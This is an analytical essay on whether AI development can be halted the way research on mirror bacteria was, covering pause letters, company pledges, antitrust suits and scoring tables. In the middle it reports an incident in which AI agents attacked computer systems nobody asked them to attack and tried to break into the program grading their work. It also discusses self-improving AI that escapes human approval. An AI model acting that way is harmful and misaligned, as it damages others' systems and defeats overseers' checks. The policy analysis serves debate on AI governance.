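Four finished cases are too few to test eight conditions. Many explanations would fit them equally well, and anyone who scores them already knows how they ended. Researchers also tend to reuse the same examples. For instance, two of the four earlier technologies that RAND compared with AI were nuclear technology and genetic engineering.

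Successful early halts are probably missing from the record. As Maas points out, people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but pay little attention to technologies that nobody built. When they do notice one, they may assume that it would never have worked. This makes restraint look rarer than it is. But people can also mistake a lack of incentive for restraint. No country has built a military base on the Moon, but this shows little about the strength of the ban, since a base would cost a fortune and have few obvious uses.

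The halt on mirror bacteria is weak evidence for a similar reason. It fails both parts of AI Impacts' test for a resisted temptation, because nobody expected to gain much from the work and the harm would have reached the people who gave it up.

Companies may still be tempted to build mirror life. John Glass told Zadeh that he could imagine a future drug company promising that its mirror life would be completely safe because it would be contained. He does not believe such a promise ("Perfect biocontainment is a myth"), but investors might. The company would have something valuable to lose by stopping and would deny that the harm could reach it, so two of the conditions that now favour the halt would be much weaker.

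### Early halts and late ones

A technology is usually easiest to stop early, when people have little evidence of what harm it will do. By the time they have the evidence, changing its course is expensive and difficult. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) cites.

Diplomacy over nuclear weapons began late. In January 1946 six governments agreed that the new United Nations should set up a commission on atomic energy. Cuéllar and colleagues point out that the United States had already bombed two cities by then, and that many countries did not want to give up the option of building such weapons. Those governments knew what the technology could do, but that knowledge also made it more attractive to them.

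An example with invented numbers shows when it makes sense to act early. Suppose that a halt today would cost 1 in lost benefits and would certainly hold. The alternative is to wait ten years and find out whether the danger is real. By then a halt would cost 20 and have only a 50% chance of holding, and a failed halt would lead to a disaster costing 1,000. If the probability that the danger is real is *p*, then

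*expected cost of waiting = p × (20 + 0.5 × 1,000) = 520p*

With a 5% chance of danger, waiting has an expected loss of 26, much more than the loss from an early halt. The early halt would be worthwhile even if the chance of danger were only 0.2%. But if halting early meant a loss of 100, because the technology had many uses, the chance of danger would have to be at least 19% to justify it. Halting work on mirror bacteria is like the case with the small loss, while a long ban on all recombinant DNA would have been closer to the one with the large loss.

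An early halt can prevent people from finding out whether it was necessary. Korzekwa notes that opponents of geoengineering experiments object that nobody has shown the technology to be safe, but the evidence is missing partly because they have stopped even small experiments. The halt on mirror bacteria carries the same risk.

Late halts do not always meet united opposition. Once a technology has an industry, some companies may prefer clear rules to uncertainty. Biogen chose Cambridge, Massachusetts, for a pilot plant because the city's rules on recombinant DNA were consistent and enforceable, according to the University of Kent commentary. But those rules governed how companies did the work, and fewer companies would have supported a rule that stopped it.

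Collingridge's remedy was to proceed in small steps and learn from each one, as Futures Garden's *Collingridge Dilemma* explains. Biologists could do this with recombinant DNA but not with a living mirror bacterium. The remedy suits research on mirror molecules much better, since chemists can stop making them.

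## Can researchers rule out dangerous AI capabilities in the same way?

At least three times since 2021, people have asked AI developers to give up or postpone something that nobody was known to have built. No developer is known to have stopped as a result. By September 2026, though, the heads of the biggest American AI companies were publicly saying that progress should slow, and some of their customers were suing them for it.

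### Three calls to stop

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger demanded a global moratorium until 2050 on "synthetic phenomenology", the creation of machines with conscious experience. The ban was meant to protect the machines themselves, and would cover both research that aims at artificial consciousness and research that "knowingly risks" it. Metzinger made the call alone, and expected researchers to refine the ban's scope step by step as they learned more.

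No government is known to have adopted Metzinger's proposed ban. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls his argument unsound as formulated because it rests on a category error. Even people who share his worry would struggle to apply the ban, because no accepted test shows whether a machine is conscious. Developers who believe that their models feel nothing could build whatever they liked without "knowingly" risking machine consciousness.

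In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, an American non-profit, wanted them to use the time to write shared safety rules. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on sale.

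More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, but no company paused. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were in a "race to the bottom" and that he had not expected the letter to stop them. By 2026 Musk was running SpaceXAI, one of the companies in the race. The institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) pointed to a stronger draft AI law in Europe and hearings in the US Congress, though it is hard to know how much the letter contributed to either. A year after the letter, Anthony Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024) still described the race as "out-of-control and unregulated". About 60% of people backed the six-month pause in polling cited by *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), so a lack of public support does not explain the failure.

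In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental work. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, reported that more than 50,000 people had signed the call. The signatories included five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders and political figures from the left and right. No country appears to have passed such a prohibition.

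Nobody has the job of deciding when either condition is met, the same fault Alta Charo found in the 2015 statement on gene editing. The conditions are also harder to satisfy than the one for mirror bacteria, because compelling evidence would not be enough if much of the public still objected. However, hardly anyone wants to pay for evidence that mirror bacteria are safe, while AI companies have billions of dollars at stake in showing that their systems are. They would therefore produce plenty of evidence, and other people would have reason to check it closely.

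*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes a similar test for a worldwide halt, which could end once humanity had "justified confidence" that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. Some uses, such as specialised systems for biology and medicine, could continue during the halt, and more would be allowed as people understood AI better.

### The companies ask to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, said the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace.

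The following month employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They believed that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results. Because no company or country felt able to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause, though they did not ask for a pause itself. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

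On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI progress for two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident that alarmed him, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that was grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

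He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind all responded favourably that day. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the whole exchange took nine hours.

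Six days later, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued the companies. Huamani (2026) reports for the Associated Press, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, that they accuse the four rivals of agreeing to give customers slower progress than competition would have. The plaintiffs object to a private agreement, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions, while Altman had said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies.

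The lawsuit may fail, but it shows a legal difficulty that the biologists did not face. They could agree not to make mirror bacteria because they were not competitors with paying customers. AI companies could afford to hold back if they all promised to, but a joint promise of that kind is suspect under competition law.

Governments have offered little help. Donald Trump dismissed the calls for regulation as part of a "conspiracy". On 29 September he and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

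In a statement on 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, instead called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. This is a plan for negotiations and does not yet bind any other government.

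On the same day, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law with five main elements, including a speed limit on AI that builds AI. Anthropic would start with a small version of the limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it would not use that model in research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that the company was delaying the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wanted the legal waiting period to be 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. Investors do not seem to have thought the sacrifice was large, though one morning's prices are weak evidence.

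These promises are much weaker than the one the mirror biologists made. Katarzyna Adamala and John Glass gave up their goal, while the AI companies are only offering to approach theirs more carefully. OpenAI, for instance, wrote in *Research acceleration* in September that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That target shows that the company's support for a slowdown has had little effect so far, though the support may still be sincere, since a company can want everyone to slow down and still race while nobody does.

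Dave Karpf (2026) also points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that everyone slow down. A leader that persuades its rivals to slow down with it stays in the lead. Adamala's warning was more believable because it went against her own plans. Amodei's proposal, however, could cost his company money or protect its position, so his sincerity is a poor guide to whether the plan is good.

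### How AI compares with mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria and dangerous AI are most alike in that both might do irreversible harm, including to the people responsible for them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that superintelligence would threaten everyone, no matter who built it or where. A government that fully believed this would have little reason to want to build it first.

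Most of the other conditions that help a halt last are missing in AI. Mirror bacteria have few practical uses, whereas Anthropic, Karpf notes, has been describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Biologists gave up the mirror cell when it was probably at least a decade away, but the next AI model is usually only months away, and its developer has already hired the staff and paid for the chips.

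Only a handful of companies can train the most advanced models, which makes limits easier to enforce. But some of them are in China, and reaching a given level of ability takes less and less computing power. The treaty proposal estimates that better methods cut the size of the chip clusters that inspectors need to monitor by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a monitoring threshold of 100,000 chips today would have to fall to about 400 in five years. A firebreak in AI would therefore shrink quickly unless the agreement also limited research into better methods, which the proposal favours.

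Useful precursors are a bigger problem in AI than in biology. Demand for mirror biology should weaken as research gets closer to the dangerous organism, but demand for AI grows as research gets closer to dangerous capabilities. An improvement that helps a model design a medicine or repair a program may also help it attack a computer or build a better model. Such an improvement could also speed up work on mirror life, although *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) says current models have little data on mirror components to learn from.

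There is also no agreed threshold for dangerous AI. "More powerful than GPT-4" was easy to understand, but GPT-4 was simply the best product on the market in March 2023, and nobody had shown that danger began there. Amodei now says that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent.

The table gives rough scores for three possible AI halts on the same scale as the historical cases, where 2 means a condition favours the halt and 0 means it works against it.

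| Condition | Mirror bacteria, 2024 | More capable general AI, 2026 | AI that improves itself without human direction, 2026 | Conscious AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from feasible | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Few capable actors | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High cost of entry | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Small prize | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Good substitutes | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Harm reaches the violator | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
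| Recognisable line | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Visible breaches | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total out of 16** | **14** | **4** | **7** | **7** |

Such totals poorly predicted how earlier halts turned out, so the difference between 4 and 7 means little. The gap between all three and mirror bacteria is too large for a few debatable scores to explain.

Conscious AI and self-improving AI reach the same total for nearly opposite reasons. Giving up conscious machines might cost companies very little, since customers want the work done and may not care whether the software feels anything. But nobody could tell whether a company had broken the ban, and the machine would suffer rather than the developer. The potential gain from self-improving AI is enormous, but a disaster would harm its developer too.

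### Which narrower target comes closest?

AI that improves itself without human direction is probably the best candidate for an early halt. Nobody is known to have built a system that can run the whole process alone. Companies can also partly substitute for it by using AI in research while people choose the goals and approve the important steps.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) discusses a proposed rule that no AI should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance, but acknowledges that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval. Approval can range from reading every change an AI makes, which clearly amounts to directing the work, to clicking "approve" on a thousand changes a day, which does not. Most real cases will be somewhere in between. Willison writes that Anthropic already produces 80% of its code with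 its own AI tool. Research could therefore cross the line without anyone deciding that it should, as can happen with any limit on a continuous scale.

A waiting period avoids some of this difficulty, because 14 days is the same for everyone. Its effect depends on how long each cycle of improvement takes. The next table uses invented cycle lengths and assumes each new model is needed to build the next one. The longer wait of 75 days is the middle of the range that Amodei wants written into law.

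| Time to build each model, without a wait | Models a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 4.6 |

A 14-day wait hardly matters when a model takes four months to build. If AI ever cut that to five days, the same wait would reduce the speed of development by about three-quarters. The rule would therefore have the most effect in the case people fear most, when AI greatly speeds up development. The real effect would be smaller than in the table, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

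The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous levels of ability. Under Anthropic's own experiment, six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, far less than the extra "year or two" that Amodei wrote in September could greatly reduce the risk. Under the proposed law, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months, which might be roughly what he asked for.

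Some proposals would stop progress for a time. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government start with a temporary, compulsory pause on making the most advanced models more capable, including models that companies use only internally. The government could enforce this by letting companies use their computers only to run existing models for customers. People would keep the AI they already have, and officials would not need to decide which experiments were dangerous. This short pause would be more like the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research than the open-ended halt on mirror bacteria.

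*Coordinated Pausing* proposes a different approach, in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities and pause if they find them. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". That phrase is easy to agree with because each expert can imagine a different threshold. Another objection, raised in the treaty proposal, is that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. The proposal would set limits low enough that developers stop before they have trained a system with such abilities.

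The halt could also begin with the hardware. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that the chips needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet, and describes a worldwide moratorium on producing more AI chips. Chip factories are few and easy to see, so such a halt would meet two conditions that AI research itself meets poorly. But hospitals, banks and scientists want the same chips, so a ban on making them would also restrict harmless work, like stopping all of biochemistry to prevent a mirror cell.

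### When the forecasts are wrong

A halt has to begin before the capability arrives, so its timing depends on forecasts. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong forecasting record, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most people, but he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and the score had reached 94% by September.

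This kind of error can ruin a sensible plan. If a dangerous capability seems to be five years away and an international agreement takes three years to negotiate, officials who wait two years before starting should finish just in time. But if the capability arrives after three years, at least one country will have it for the last two years of the negotiations.

Mirror biologists can overestimate how long they have by several years and still have time to act. In AI, an error of two years may be longer than the time that remains. In September 2026, OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher was 18 months away. Todd's finding that company leaders were slightly too optimistic suggests that OpenAI may miss its target, but it is not a good reason to ignore the target.

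Todd's review covers a short period, and forecasters who have been too cautious may now overcorrect. The review also concerns what AI can do and how much it earns, not how dangerous it is. An AI could, for example, do very well on mathematics problems and still be easy to control.

Estimates of the danger itself are much further apart, which makes a voluntary halt fragile. Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This is a reasonable rule for one company, but if every company follows it, the race continues until the last confident one changes its mind. If five developers each independently had a 70% chance of finding strong evidence of danger convincing, there would be only about a 17% chance that all five would stop.

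This is another example of the unilateralist's curse. The scientists who doubt that mirror bacteria are dangerous are not known to be making them, whereas many of the people who think AI's dangers are manageable run the companies that would have to stop.

World leaders may also be unwilling to act on a forecast alone. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* includes a plan for a "last-minute wake-up", in which governments act only after AI has become very advanced and done substantial harm. The September pledges fit this pattern on a small scale. The 2023 letter warned of risks that had not yet appeared, and no company paused. Three years later, after agents had attacked real computer systems, the leaders of several companies endorsed a slowdown within hours.

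### Would a pause do more good than harm?

The case for a pause is that if AI does more and more of the work of improving AI, its abilities may grow faster than people can learn to check and control them. A pause would give researchers time to study models that already misbehave, and governments time to write rules before the next emergency. In an appeal published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws said that coordinated efforts to slow the most advanced development are "likely the only mechanisms" that can prevent a catastrophe.

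People have long asked what anyone would do with the extra time from a pause, and Amodei thinks there was no good answer in 2023. In his view, studying that year's weak models to learn how to control powerful ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that current models are capable enough to teach researchers a great deal. He may be right about the science, but his argument also shows why AI is so hard to stop. Developers had little to learn from a pause when it would have been easier, and now that they could learn a lot, they have investors, customers and rivals to worry about. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, and it leaves few good times to pause.

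Delaying AI also harms people if it delays cures. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If risks are weighed against lost benefits, as they usually are, a permanent halt on AI would therefore need far stronger evidence of danger than the halt on mirror bacteria does. A short pause would need less evidence because it only postpones the benefits. Several of the proposals would also allow existing models and specialised medical systems to stay in use.

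The most common objection in Washington to a pause is that China wouldn't pause too. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Amodei also thinks that a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

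*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that a moratorium serves a country's own interest once the harm from losing control of AI is large enough compared with what the country could gain by winning. The mathematics is the same as in a stag hunt, and the argument works only if officials believe in the danger. In his remark, Bessent assumes that losing the race is the worst outcome, and anyone who assumes that will always keep racing. China and the United States have at least begun to discuss accidents. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is far less than an agreement to stop, but it would be useful to such an agreement.

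Amodei's compromise is to slow down by less than the American lead. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways of restraining China. But he considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and thinks the company's own racing encourages others to race. A slowdown that lasts only as long as a lead also ends at the worst time, when rivals have caught up and everyone's models are more powerful.

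In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would instead put the effort into reforming institutions and strengthening society's resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They agree that AI will transform society and keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer and on open-ended ones. They think how quickly AI affects society depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on how capable the models are.

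If they are right, a pause on new models would achieve less than its supporters hope. Many harms would come from how people use existing systems, and companies, schools and courts would need to adapt whether or not laboratories stopped. Resilience also helps against dangers that nobody predicted, and a country can build it without the agreement of rivals such as China, for example by improving the security of its hospitals.

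Their argument is weaker against an AI that acts by itself. The agents in the OpenAI incident did not need an organisation to adopt them before they could attack other people's computers. AI research also partly consists of tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as whether a program runs faster, so it may be one of the areas where progress is quickest. And organisations that change slowly would benefit from more time to prepare, so someone who accepts most of what Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan say about society could still support a temporary slowdown.
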